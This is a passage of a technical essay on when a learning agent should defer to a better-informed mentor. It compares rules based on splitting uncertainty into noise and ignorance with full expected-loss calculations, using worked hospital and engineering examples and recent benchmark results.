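A mentor can also do better than the agent's A without any information the agent lacks, if the agent's model class is too narrow. Franc and Paplham assume that the class contains the truth. An agent that fits a straight line to a curve may estimate that its regret is small, because it compares itself only with the best straight line. Paplhám and colleagues count this error as regret, because they compare the model with the best prediction under the true distribution, whatever the model class. A mentor can't outperform that benchmark just by using a better model class, but the benchmark still uses only the agent's inputs.

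We can use data to check whether the premise is plausible. If a mentor's decisions are statistically independent of the outcomes among patients with identical records, the mentor can't have a lower expected loss than the best predictor from those records. Alur and colleagues tested the emergency doctors' decisions and found that they were not independent in this sense. This removes one reason for ignoring noise, but it doesn't establish that deferring is worthwhile.

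### Imitating a mentor who sees more

The same premise lies behind deferring on disagreement, and an imitating agent can do real harm when it fails. Suppose the agent learns to copy the bedside mentor in case A. This mentor treats the 70% of patients who lack the sign and withholds treatment from the rest. The agent can't see the sign, so it learns only that the mentor treats 70% of patients with this record. Once its models agree on that figure, it stops asking and treats a random 70%. Its expected loss is

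0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.33.

The mentor's is 0.12, and the agent could have had 0.30 by treating everyone. The mentor based the decision on something the agent couldn't see, which made it look like a coin toss.

Cohen and colleagues' strongest guarantees don't cover this situation because they apply only in a *fair* environment, where an action's consequences don't depend on who chose it. Here, none of the patients the demonstrator treats react badly, but 30% of those the agent treats do, although their records are identical. Without fairness, the agent's action frequencies still converge to the demonstrator's, and it still asks for help less and less often, but the outcomes may differ from those the demonstrator would have produced.

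Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the *imitation gap*. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) explains it with a student who starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and always heads straight there, but the student can see only a short distance. When the student sees only empty corridor, the teacher's instruction is equally likely to be "left" or "right", so the student learns to choose at random.

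A sensible student would walk to one end and turn round if the goal wasn't there. If N is 10 and the student can see one cell ahead, this takes 19 steps on average. A student that chooses left or right at random at every step needs 81 steps on average just to come within sight of either end. In the paper's experiments, students also learned better policies from teachers whose view of the world was closer to their own.

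Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *RAIL* (2026) compares ways to train a student whose teacher has private information. In one, DAgger, the student asks the teacher what to do in situations the student gets into. This worked better than copying recorded behaviour, but didn't resolve the mismatch in information. *RAIL*'s own method trains the teacher to suppress information that the student lacks, and in two of its test environments the student then performed as well as the teacher. A designer can do this when the teacher is a program, but a doctor who ignored the sign at the bedside would only treat patients worse.

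A student that must eventually act alone needs a solution of this kind, but an agent that can defer doesn't, because the mentor's decision about the present patient already uses the sign. The disagreement rule, however, stops the agent from deferring when it can predict how often the mentor treats patients but not which ones.

### How much of the noise the mentor removes

None of these papers gives the following formula, but it takes only one step to derive from the split. Suppose the mentor's expected loss is lower than A by a share κ, so that it equals (1 − κ)A. The agent's own expected loss is A + E, and the gain from deferring is therefore

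(A + E) − (1 − κ)A = κA + E.

If κ is 0, the mentor removes none of the noise, and the agent should follow the epistemic rule and defer when E exceeds the fee. If κ is 1, the mentor has no loss, and the agent should defer when its own total expected loss exceeds the fee, which is Chow's rule with the fee as the penalty for abstaining.

The bedside mentor falls between these extremes. In case A, κ is 1 − 0.12/0.30 = 0.6, and the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0 = 0.18. In case B, κ is 1 − 0.12/0.20 = 0.4, and the gain is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.18. Comparing the losses directly gives the same gains. Nobody can reach κ = 1 for these patients, because even someone who knew the outcome would have to withhold treatment from those who would react. An agent that assumed κ = 1 would pay a fee of up to 0.30 for a gain of 0.18.

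κ is negative if the mentor does worse than the best predictor using the agent's inputs. In the earlier example of a laboratory result that only the agent can read, suppose the 10% reaction rate is known exactly, so that A = 0.10 and E = 0. The mentor's expected loss is 0.40, which makes κ equal to −3 and the gain −0.30. (If A is zero and the mentor still makes mistakes, no value of κ fits, and the agent has to compare the losses directly.)

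The formula's result also changes when the designer relabels noise as ignorance. In the rewritten model of case A, each patient has a separate parameter that determines whether they will react. Someone who knew this parameter would have an expected loss of 0.12, so 0.18 of the agent's 0.30 expected loss now counts as regret.

| Model of case A | Mentor | A | E | κ | Gain κA + E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
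| One rate for all patients | Rate | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One rate for all patients | Bedside | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| A parameter for each patient | Rate | 0.12 | 0.18 | −1.5 | 0 |
| A parameter for each patient | Bedside | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

Relabelling changes A, E and κ but not the gain, because the gain depends only on the two expected losses. The epistemic rule is right for the rate mentor under one model and for the bedside mentor under the other.

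A designer could use one compromise value of κ for every case. With κ = 0.5 and the bedside mentor, the agent would estimate a gain of 0.15 in case A and 0.20 in case B. Both estimates lead to the right decision at a fee of 0.05. The agent would wrongly keep case A at a fee of 0.16 and wrongly defer in case B at 0.19, but the losses would be only 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

The mistakes are more serious when κ varies between cases that look the same to the agent. If a wrong guess has a loss of 1, the chatbot that has to guess which dollar a user means has A = 0.30 and E = 0 for every such request. A user who knows the answer has κ = 1, so asking gains 0.30. A user whose invoice only says "dollars" has κ = 0, so asking gains nothing. No weighting of A and E can separate these users. Lin and colleagues describe clarifying questions as a way to resolve aleatoric uncertainty, but under the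 epistemic rule the chatbot would never ask either user.

### Limits on both loss and regret

A weighted sum of the same two quantities appears in a theorem by Paplhám and colleagues, who consider a predictor that may abstain. Its designer wants it to answer as many inputs as possible, subject to a limit on the average loss of its answers and another on their average regret. The theorem shows that the best predictor answers when

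(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ,

for some threshold τ and some λ between 1/2 and 1. With λ = 1/2, the predictor decides by total expected loss, and with λ = 1, by regret alone. Here A and E are the true values for each input, which a learner can only estimate.

The proof puts a price on each limit. In the simplest version, the limits apply to the total loss and total regret of the answered inputs. Answering one more input is worth 1, but uses up A + E of the allowance for loss, at a price p, and E of the allowance for regret, at a price q. The predictor should answer if

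p(A + E) + qE < 1.

Dividing by 2p + q makes the weights on A and E add up to 1 and gives λ = (p + q)/(2p + q). Each multiplier, p or q, is 0 if its limit makes no difference. If only the limit on loss matters, q is 0 and λ is 1/2. If only the limit on regret matters, p is 0 and λ is 1. Limits on the averages lead to a rule of the same form.

With λ = 1/(1 + κ), the weighted sum is the gain κA + E divided by 1 + κ, so the two formulas rank cases in the same way if κ is the same for every case and lies between 0 and 1. But they solve different problems. In the theorem, κ corresponds to p/(p + q), which depends on the designer's limits and is the same for every input. When an agent defers, κ depends on what the mentor knows about the case. The theorem also treats every abstention alike, regardless of who handles the input afterwards, so it doesn't justify using a single λ to choose which cases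 to hand over.

Two images from the same paper show that the order of rejection can depend on the mentor. The first image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the model gives each a probability of one half. Under the logarithmic penalty, A is 0.69 nats and E is 0. The second is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.60 nats. A predictor that uses total loss rejects the first image before the second, while one that uses regret rejects the second before the first. For a fixed κ, the order changes at κ = 0.86.

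Suppose the agent can send only one of these images to a mentor. A mentor who knows cats and dogs well but sees the same blurred picture can't do better than even odds on the first image, so the agent should send the second. If the mentor took the photographs and remembers both animals, deferring gains 0.69 nats on the first image and 0.60 on the second, so the agent should send the first.

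## What the expected loss of a single case leaves out

All of these rules consider one case at a time, but an agent in regular use handles many. Two kinds of case with the same expected loss may then need different treatment, because errors on several cases may share a cause, because an answer about one patient may help with later ones, or because a designer may want the agent to take more care when it doesn't know the odds. Each could be a reason to bring back the aleatoric-epistemic distinction, unless a fuller calculation of losses already accounts for it.

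### A hundred patients at once

Suppose the agent has to decide whether to treat two groups of 100 patients: group A, who are like the patient in case A, and group B, who are like the patient in case B. It must treat everyone in a group or no one, and it can't wait to see how any of them respond. The patients in group B all have the same new kind of record, so they share a single reaction rate, either 0 or 60%. If the agent treats everyone, it expects 30 reactions in each group.

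The uncertainty around that figure is very different. If r is the reaction rate, the variance of the number of reactions among n patients is

n · E[r(1 − r)] + n² · Var(r).

In group A the agent knows the rate, so Var(r) is zero. The variance of the number of reactions is 100 × 0.21 = 21, and the standard deviation is about 4.6. In group B, under squared error, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, E[r(1 − r)], is 0.12 and the epistemic part, Var(r), is 0.09. The variance of the number of reactions is 12 + 900 = 912, and the standard deviation is about 30. Individual luck largely cancels out over 100 patients, but an unknown rate affects them all in the same direction. The chance of more than 50 reactions is about 1 in 100,000 in group A. In group B it is about 49%, because more than 50 patients almost always react when the rate is 60%.

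This makes no difference if each reaction adds 1 to the loss and each untreated patient adds 0.4, because the expected total is then the sum of the individual expected losses, however strongly the cases depend on one another. It matters when the loss grows faster than the number of reactions. For example, if the loss were the square of that number, treating everyone would have an expected loss of 921 in group A and 1,812 in group B.

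A threshold can have an even larger effect. Suppose more than 50 reactions would close the hospital ward, adding a loss of 100. Treating everyone still has an expected loss of about 30 in group A, but in group B it rises to about 79. Treating no one has a loss of 40 in either group, so the agent should treat group A but not group B.

The threshold also makes the rate mentor more valuable. That mentor would choose the right policy for group B and has an expected loss of 20. The agent's best policy has an expected loss of 30 without the threshold and 40 with it, so deferring to the mentor reduces the expected loss by 10 or 20 respectively. An agent that multiplied its single-case gain of 0.10 by 100 would get 10, which is half the true gain with the threshold.

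In *Engineering Decisions Under Risk-Averseness*, Rockafellar and Royset explain that a risk-neutral engineer compares designs by their expected values, while a risk-averse one may use a nonlinear utility function or a criterion based on the probability of failure.

### Failures with a common cause

TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, defines dependence as how the probability of one event changes given that another has happened. One patient's reaction leaves the next patient's risk at 30% in group A but raises it from 30% to 60% in group B, where a reaction rules out a rate of 0.

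Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had this kind of dependence in mind when they warned engineers against mislabelling uncertainty. They demonstrate it with two simple examples, one about systems and one about reliability over time. Invented figures show that a shared unknown can raise or lower the risk in such problems.

A reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But the 1% might instead reflect ignorance about the design. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the pumps share a flaw that makes each fail 10% of the time, and without the flaw they never fail. The chance of losing both is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times as high. Adding a third pump divides the first figure by 100, but the second only by 10.

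The same ignorance can reduce the risk over time. If a building has an independent 1% chance of collapse each year, its chance of collapsing within 50 years is about 39%. If it instead has a 10% chance of being weak, and weak buildings have a 10% chance of collapse each year while strong ones never collapse, its chance of collapsing within 50 years can't exceed 10%. Each year the building stands is also evidence that it is strong. TU Delft's example, a dike ring, is similar because it is a series system, which fails if any segment does. A shared unknown makes it more likely that all the segments hold.

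Julitz and Tordeux (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, discuss this problem in vehicles. The car industry's safety standard requires designers to consider dependence from causes such as shared inputs, shared resources and identical components. Julitz and Tordeux cite early results on self-driving cars in which dependence reduced the benefit of having several sensors, but note that reliability can improve significantly in other situations. Using a second program as a mentor carries a similar risk, because if it learned from the same records as the agent, it may make the same mistake about all 100 patients.

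These calculations require a *joint distribution*, which assigns probabilities to combinations of outcomes across cases, but not the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The labels can even mislead about whether uncertainty is shared across cases. In the rewritten model of case A, where each patient has a separate parameter, all the uncertainty is epistemic. But the parameters are independent, so the number of reactions among 100 patients still has a standard deviation of 4.6. Aleatoric uncertainty can also be shared. A seismologist may treat the date of the next earthquake as pure chance, yet one earthquake shakes every building in a city.

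A joint distribution does contain a split of its own. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of yes-or-no cases could continue forever, and the order of the cases makes no difference to their probability, they behave like independent draws at a single unknown rate. The agent's uncertainty about that rate is the shared part, and relabelling can't change it because the joint distribution determines it. Both models of case A give a rate of exactly 30%. SSHAC, the seismic hazard committee, cited a result by de Finetti as the theoretical foundation for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies panel objected that the result doesn't show how to separate them in practice or how to make decisions with them.

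### One answer for many patients

Suppose the 100 patients arrive one at a time, and the agent can learn between them. In case B, the rate mentor's decision about one patient reveals the rate, and the agent can use it for the other 99. Its total expected loss is 20 plus one fee of 0.05, compared with 30 for an agent that treats everyone and learns nothing from the outcomes. Even a single fee of 5 would leave the agent better off, although the single-case comparison rules out any fee above 0.10.

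In case A, an answer doesn't help with later patients, because the sign that the bedside mentor looks for concerns only the current patient. The agent therefore has to ask 100 times for 100 patients. Each answer gains 0.18 for a fee of 0.05, so the net gain over all 100 is 13. At a fee of 0.20, which is more than each answer gains, the agent should never ask, however many patients remain.

Agrell, Dahl and Hafver (2021), in *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, express the difference in a formula. They study digital twins, which are simulation models that engineers update with data from a physical system. If Y is the outcome, θ the parameter and I some new information, their *epistemic updating* gives the distribution

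P_new(Y) = ∫ P(Y | θ) dP(θ | I).

The epistemic update changes the beliefs about the parameter θ but not the noise, so it produces a forecast for the next patient of the same kind. If the information I is the present patient's outcome, ordinary conditioning makes that outcome certain, while the epistemic update uses only what the outcome reveals about θ.

An answer can be useful in both ways. In case B, a patient with the bedside mentor's sign proves the rate is 60%, and each patient without it makes a rate of 0 more likely. After two patients without the sign, the next patient's risk has fallen from 30% to about 8%, and the gain from asking is just below 0.05. The agent should then treat patients without asking, and call the mentor again only if someone reacts. With this policy, its expected loss over 100 patients, including fees, is about 14.6, compared with 17 if it always asks.

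Faber's *Risk assessment and decision making in civil engineering* presents this kind of calculation, called *pre-posterior analysis*, as part of the Bayesian framework for engineering decisions. Before running a test, the analyst finds the best decision after each possible result and averages the losses. To do this for a series of patients, the agent needs a joint distribution over answers and later outcomes, but it doesn't need to label any of the unknowns as aleatoric or epistemic.

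Agrell and colleagues explain that an exact solution is usually infeasible to compute because the number of possible sequences of decisions and results grows exponentially. Methods for planning experiments on structures therefore tend to look only one step ahead. This approach can be hard to apply when experiments differ in cost, for example if the only workable plan starts with an expensive experiment whose benefit comes later. A question that costs 5 and helps 100 patients has the same structure. Agrell and colleagues instead train a neural network by reinforcement learning to approximate the full plan.

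A simpler method is to ask a mentor whenever the answer is expected to give enough information about the parameter. The rate mentor's answer gives 1 bit about the rate in case B and none in case A, so this method finds answers that the agent could reuse. But the answer in case B gives 1 bit whether 100 patients are still to come or only one, while the expected saving is 10 with 100 patients and 0.10 with one. An agent using this method would also never call the bedside mentor in case A, and would miss the net gain of 13.

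Information may also arrive without anyone asking for it. The National Academies panel wanted builders to allow for this, but thought that forecasting changes in a site's estimated hazard would be too demanding even for critical facilities. It suggested instead that each expert calculate a mean hazard, and that the builder check how much the means differ. Each mean is insensitive to the expert's choice of model type, so the comparison avoids the problem with fractile curves. The panel admitted that the comparison is an imperfect substitute for forecasting, because it assumes that new evidence may prove one of the present experts right.

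### Learning by trial and error

The saving of 10 in case B assumes that the agent learns nothing from the patients it treats. If it can see the outcomes, it can treat everyone without asking a mentor until the first reaction, which proves that the rate is 60%, and then stop. If the rate is 60%, this loses only 0.33 more on average than knowing the rate from the start. Since the two rates are equally likely, the expected saving from asking the rate mentor is about 0.17, before the fee.

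Trial and error works so well here because the loss from a reaction is only 1. If it were 100, treating the first patient would have an expected loss of 30, and discovering that the drug is safe would save at most 20 on average. An agent without a mentor would therefore withhold treatment from all 100 patients, lose 40, and never learn the rate. One question to the rate mentor would reduce the expected loss to 20 plus the fee.

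*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* is about losses of this sort and defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Learning theory usually assumes such harm cannot occur. In standard online learning, an agent learns by repeatedly interacting with an unknown environment, and its actions have no lasting effect. Online reinforcement learning allows lasting effects but typically makes other assumptions, such as that every effect can be reversed.

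Even a small risk of catastrophe becomes serious when it is repeated. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one. An agent that weighs expected loss one case at a time might still accept each of those risks, because the fee for asking is larger than the expected loss that asking would avoid.

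This is still a calculation of expected loss, but it covers the whole series of decisions and includes the value of surviving to make later ones. Its probabilities are harder to defend, because an agent has no record of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the agent's even odds on the two reaction rates may be little more than a guess.

### Unknown odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows how people treat such guesses. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two. The player names a colour, picks an urn, and wins a prize for drawing that colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, because if red is less likely than one half, black must be more likely.

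This preference is called *ambiguity aversion*. An ambiguity-averse agent would want to separate case A, where it knows the odds, from case B. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* similarly criticizes the prominence of probability theory for blurring the distinction between variable phenomena and missing information. It attributes to the Bayesian school the claim that a single probability distribution can model uncertainty from either source.

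Economists have developed several rules for ambiguity-averse choice. One is *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced in 1989. The chooser has a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

The *smooth model* of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, from 2005, is less extreme and also assigns a probability to each distribution in the set. Written in terms of losses, it picks the action a with the lowest value of

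E_θ[ψ(E[ℓ(a, Y) | θ])].

The inner average is the expected loss for a given parameter θ, and the outer average is taken over the possible values of θ. If ψ is a straight line, the rule amounts to minimising expected loss. If ψ curves upwards, the rule penalises actions whose expected loss depends heavily on θ.

The table applies these rules to a single patient in case B. The smooth model uses ψ(x) = x², and the last column gives the square root of the result so that it is in units of loss.

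| Choice | Loss if rate is 0 | Loss if rate is 60% | Average | Worst case | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Withhold | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ask the rate mentor | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Ask the bedside mentor | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

If only the rate mentor is on call, a worst-case agent withholds treatment rather than asking. If the rate is 60%, the mentor would withhold treatment too, so the agent would pay the fee without changing the decision. Pessimism alone therefore doesn't make an agent ask for help. The same agent does ask the bedside mentor, who can identify the patients who won't react even if the rate is 60%.

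A less extreme pessimist also asks the rate mentor. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of the 60% rate could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. In the worst case, treating has an expected loss of 0.42, withholding 0.40 and asking 0.33. Withholding has the lowest worst-case loss only if the agent considers a probability above 0.875 possible. An agent using the smooth model asks the mentor when ψ is the square, but withholds when ψ is the sixth power or higher.

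### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter combine a worst-case rule with a separate reason to ask for help. Their agent has a countable set of *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions and everything that has happened so far. The agent updates its confidence in these models by Bayes' rule.

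1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a number β. An agent with β = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".
2. For every possible policy, it finds the lowest expected future reward that any of the kept models predicts. It selects the policy for which this figure is highest, and that figure is its *pessimistic value*.
3. It also has a set of models of the mentor, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the expected reward if that mentor acted in that world.
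4. It defers if the result exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows the policy from the second step.

We can apply this to case B by looking only one patient ahead and setting the reward to 1 minus the loss. We set β to 0.95 and draw the random amount uniformly from 0 to 2. The agent keeps both possible rates, so its worst-case reward is 0.40 for treating and 0.60 for withholding. It therefore withholds treatment unless it defers.

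Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to treat all such patients or none. In a quarter of its draws, the mentor treats and the rate is 0, so the expected reward is 1. That is 0.40 above the pessimistic value, and the random amount is lower than 0.40 one fifth of the time. No other draw can lead the agent to defer, so it defers with a probability of 5%.

If the mentor treats the patient and nothing goes wrong, the agent becomes more likely to ask again. After the mentor has treated four patients without a reaction, the probability that the rate is 60% is below 5%. The agent then drops that model and starts treating patients itself. If the rate is 0, reaching this point takes about 38 patients on average, and the agent withholds treatment from 34 of them.

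This agent makes poor use of what its mentor knows. It updates its world-models only from observations and rewards, so it learns nothing about the rate from the mentor's decision to treat. An agent with a joint distribution over the mentor's answers and the outcomes would have learned the rate from the first answer.

The agent also can't represent the bedside mentor's sign, because its models of the mentor depend only on the shared history. In case A, it would model the mentor as treating a random 70% of patients, which has an expected reward of 0.67. That is less than the 0.70 expected from treating everyone, so the agent would never ask the mentor.

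Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both in the agent's sets. In the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking approaches 0. The third result concerns safety. Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, and suppose that the agent's world-models are complex enough to detect it. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

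1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c compares w with the prior probability of a rival model. Both models make the same predictions until the event happens, so no evidence before then can favour either one. After the event, the rival predicts zero reward forever. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the rival among its models, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses a different action, or defers if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

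The designers don't need to describe the catastrophe or even recognise it at once. But the guarantee may require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β has to be 0.9999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. Designers can raise w by letting the mentor make all the decisions at first.

The theorem doesn't cover what the mentor does, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter also found that pessimism doesn't make the agent copy its mentor. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads has twice the reward, the agent will choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. The agent is idealised and could be run only with very simple sets of models. The results on reward and asking hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent takes to match its mentor or how often it asks before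 then.

### The expected-utility reply

A Bayesian would reply that the agent needs no special caution about unknown odds. In *Structural and System Reliability*, Der Kiureghian uses ordinary probability for both kinds of uncertainty and combines them in a "predictive estimate", because the purpose of the analysis is to make decisions. An engineer without time to drill at a building site still has to estimate the probable depth of the bedrock, perhaps from nearby boreholes. For Der Kiureghian, the probability the engineer assigns to a given depth is a degree of belief.

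In case B, by the agent's own probabilities, the expected loss is 0.25 for asking the rate mentor and 0.40 for withholding treatment. The worst-case rule withholds treatment to avoid a 0.05 fee that might bring no benefit, and this adds 0.15 to the expected loss per patient.

People nevertheless want more caution than an expected loss seems to justify. Maes and Faber (2007), in *Preferences, utility and risk perception in engineering decision making*, argue that the risk aversion in nonlinear utility functions can almost always be explained by indirect and follow-up consequences that the analyst left out. For example, an analyst who forgot the ward closure would need a strongly curved utility function to explain why 51 reactions are so much worse than 50, but one who included it could simply minimise expected loss.

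Some caution about unknown odds may have similar causes. A wrong estimate of an unknown reaction rate can harm many patients at once, and asking a question now may prevent later losses. The agent can include both effects in its expected loss once it has a joint distribution. But Maes and Faber's argument is about risk aversion, and it doesn't explain the preference in Ellsberg's experiment, where the player makes a single bet for a fixed prize.

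The rules for ambiguity also depend on the choice of model, as the engineers' fractile curves do. The designer must choose which uncertainties to average within each model and which to treat as differences between models. With the original model of case A, an agent without a mentor treats the patient under either rule, because there is only one possible rate and treating has an expected loss of 0.30. In the rewritten model, treating has a loss of 0 or 1, depending on the patient's own parameter. Treating then has a worst-case loss of 1 and a smooth-model score of 0.55, so both rules withhold treatment from the same patient.

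Agents rarely know the odds exactly. The 30% in case A is an estimate from past records, like the wind statistics that Li and colleagues discuss. If based on 3,000 records, that estimate would have a standard error of just under one percentage point. A cautious agent should then treat cases A and B differently only to the extent that it knows one rate better than the other.

The smooth model allows for such differences of degree, but it requires a second-order distribution, which gives the probability of each possible rate. For a long series of similar patients, a designer could derive this distribution from the joint distribution using de Finetti's theorem, and relabelling would then no longer affect the rule. The designer would still have to choose how sharply ψ curves. A worst-case rule requires a set of models, which a single joint distribution doesn't determine.

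## How well the split and the expected losses can be estimated

The examples so far used given numbers, such as even odds on two reaction rates and a mentor with an expected loss of 0.12. A real agent has to estimate such numbers from data. If designers could accurately measure the epistemic part of the agent's uncertainty but not the expected losses, they would have a practical reason to keep the split, whatever its logical faults.

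### How much more data would help

In case B, the entropy split puts the epistemic part at 0.396 bits. This is the average fall in entropy the agent expects from further records. Entropy would fall by 0.881 bits if the records showed a reaction rate of 0, and rise by 0.090 bits if they showed a rate of 60%. The average is accurate only if the agent's even odds on the two rates are accurate. If the drug were safe for nine in ten new kinds of patient, the average fall would be 0.784 bits, about twice the agent's estimate.

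*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, even in favourable conditions, mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much entropy would fall with unlimited further data. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on two very simple models that allowed exact Bayesian updating and were guaranteed to converge to the truth with unlimited data. They trained the models on between 1 and 1,000 observations. With few observations, the estimate could be far off, because a model trained on little data simulates future data poorly. The error shrank as observations accumulated. In some earlier published results, assuming that more data would remove all the uncertainty would apparently have been more accurate than using mutual information. Mutual information is therefore least reliable when the agent has little data, which is when a designer would most want to use it.

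Mutual information still works well for choosing which examples to label. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues describe, it beat total entropy at this even though it was the worse estimate of what unlimited data would achieve. They suggest it succeeds because it tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. So its success in active learning doesn't show that it measures reducible uncertainty accurately.

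The agent's expected loss depends on the same even odds. If the drug is safe for nine in ten new kinds of patient, treating them has an average loss of 0.06, not 0.30, and the average regret is 0.02, not 0.10. A hospital can discover the error in the expected loss by treating such patients and counting the reactions. But to discover the error in the regret, it would also have to know the best choice for each kind of patient, and one outcome per kind doesn't show that.

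### Estimates that rise and fall together

If a method separates noise from ignorance, its two estimates should sometimes differ on which cases are uncertain. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found no pair that kept the two kinds of uncertainty apart in practice. Paplhám and colleagues report that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in that study had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on standard benchmarks. (A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates were capturing the same thing.

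Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties may be correlated too. For example, a classifier may make most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images, and an accurate method would then give those images high scores for both. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the true uncertainties on one set of images and up to 0.62 on others. A high correlation between the estimates therefore doesn't by itself show that they are wrong. But when both uncertainties rank cases in nearly the same order, separating them can do little to improve a deferral rule.

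### Fourteen methods and fifty labels per image

To compute the true parts, Paplhám and colleagues needed the true probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't contain, so they used images that many people had labelled. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat, they take the true probability of "cat" to be 0.9. With these probabilities, they could compute a classifier's regret on each image. They also used DCIC, a group of eight image datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, in which people guessed ages from photographs of faces.

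They ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified images with high regret, and then by performance on three other tasks that researchers use to evaluate such estimates: detecting images from outside the training distribution, choosing images to label, and choosing when to abstain to reduce total loss. The table gives the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others. The column for repeat runs shows how well the regret ranking agrees with itself when the networks are retrained from a different random start.

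| Images | Repeat runs | Unfamiliar images (similar / dissimilar) | Choosing labels | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians exclude three datasets on which the regret ranking was unstable. On the rest, the regret ranking was reproducible but only weakly related to the rankings for spotting unfamiliar images or for choosing labels. A designer who picks the best method for spotting unfamiliar images may therefore get one of the worst for estimating regret.

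Abstaining to reduce total loss gave the most similar ranking. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data, because on most of these datasets the images with the highest loss also had the highest regret. The agreement can break down when a classifier learns from the full distribution of human labels, because more of its remaining loss is then noise. On one set of tree images, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

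The benchmark also bears on the formula κA + E, which gives the gain from deferring to a mentor who removes a share κ of the noise. An agent using this formula would need separate estimates of A and E. The theorem about limits on loss and regret also uses a weighted sum of A and E, so Paplhám and colleagues measured how close each method could come to the best possible choices across all weightings. On their scale, 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. Loss and regret clearly differed on two datasets, so separate estimates could have helped. On those datasets, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically narrowed the gap to optimal by only 4% and 9% compared with the better estimate alone, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. Even these results are optimistic, because the weights were fitted to the test images.

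There is hardly any evidence so far that estimating the two parts separately improves decisions about when to abstain, though only two datasets were tested and better methods may appear. The result for choosing labels also weakens the designer's appeal to active learning. On DCIC, using even the *true* regret to choose which images to label usually did no better than choosing at random, though it did help on APPA-REAL.

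### A second opinion on every X-ray

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate the split with a guarantee. Its example is a model that reads X-rays and predicts whether a bone needs a cast. The model might give many scans a probability of 50% because every one of them is ambiguous, or because half clearly show that a cast is necessary, half clearly show that it isn't, and the model can't tell which is which. If each scan has only one label, both situations produce half yes and half no, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

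Suppose two doctors label each scan independently. They disagree on about half the scans if every scan is ambiguous, and on none if every scan is clear.

The same method works for the patients. Suppose the agent predicts a 30% risk for many kinds of record, and the hospital has outcomes for two patients of each kind. If every kind has a reaction rate of 30%, both patients react in 0.3² = 9% of pairs. If half the kinds have a rate of 0 and half a rate of 60%, both react in 0.5 × 0.6² = 18% of pairs. Subtracting 0.09 from the observed share gives the epistemic part under squared error, which is 0 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.01, so the hospital could easily tell the two cases apart.

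Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor matching the distribution of such repeated labels correctly estimates the aleatoric part on average across inputs that receive the same prediction. Their proof assumes nothing about how the data arise. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, two labels per input are enough to estimate the aleatoric part, but recovering the whole distribution of underlying probabilities takes more. For yes-or-no outcomes, their general bound on the error from having only k labels per input is 1/√k, so keeping that error to at most 0.1 could require 100 labels per input.

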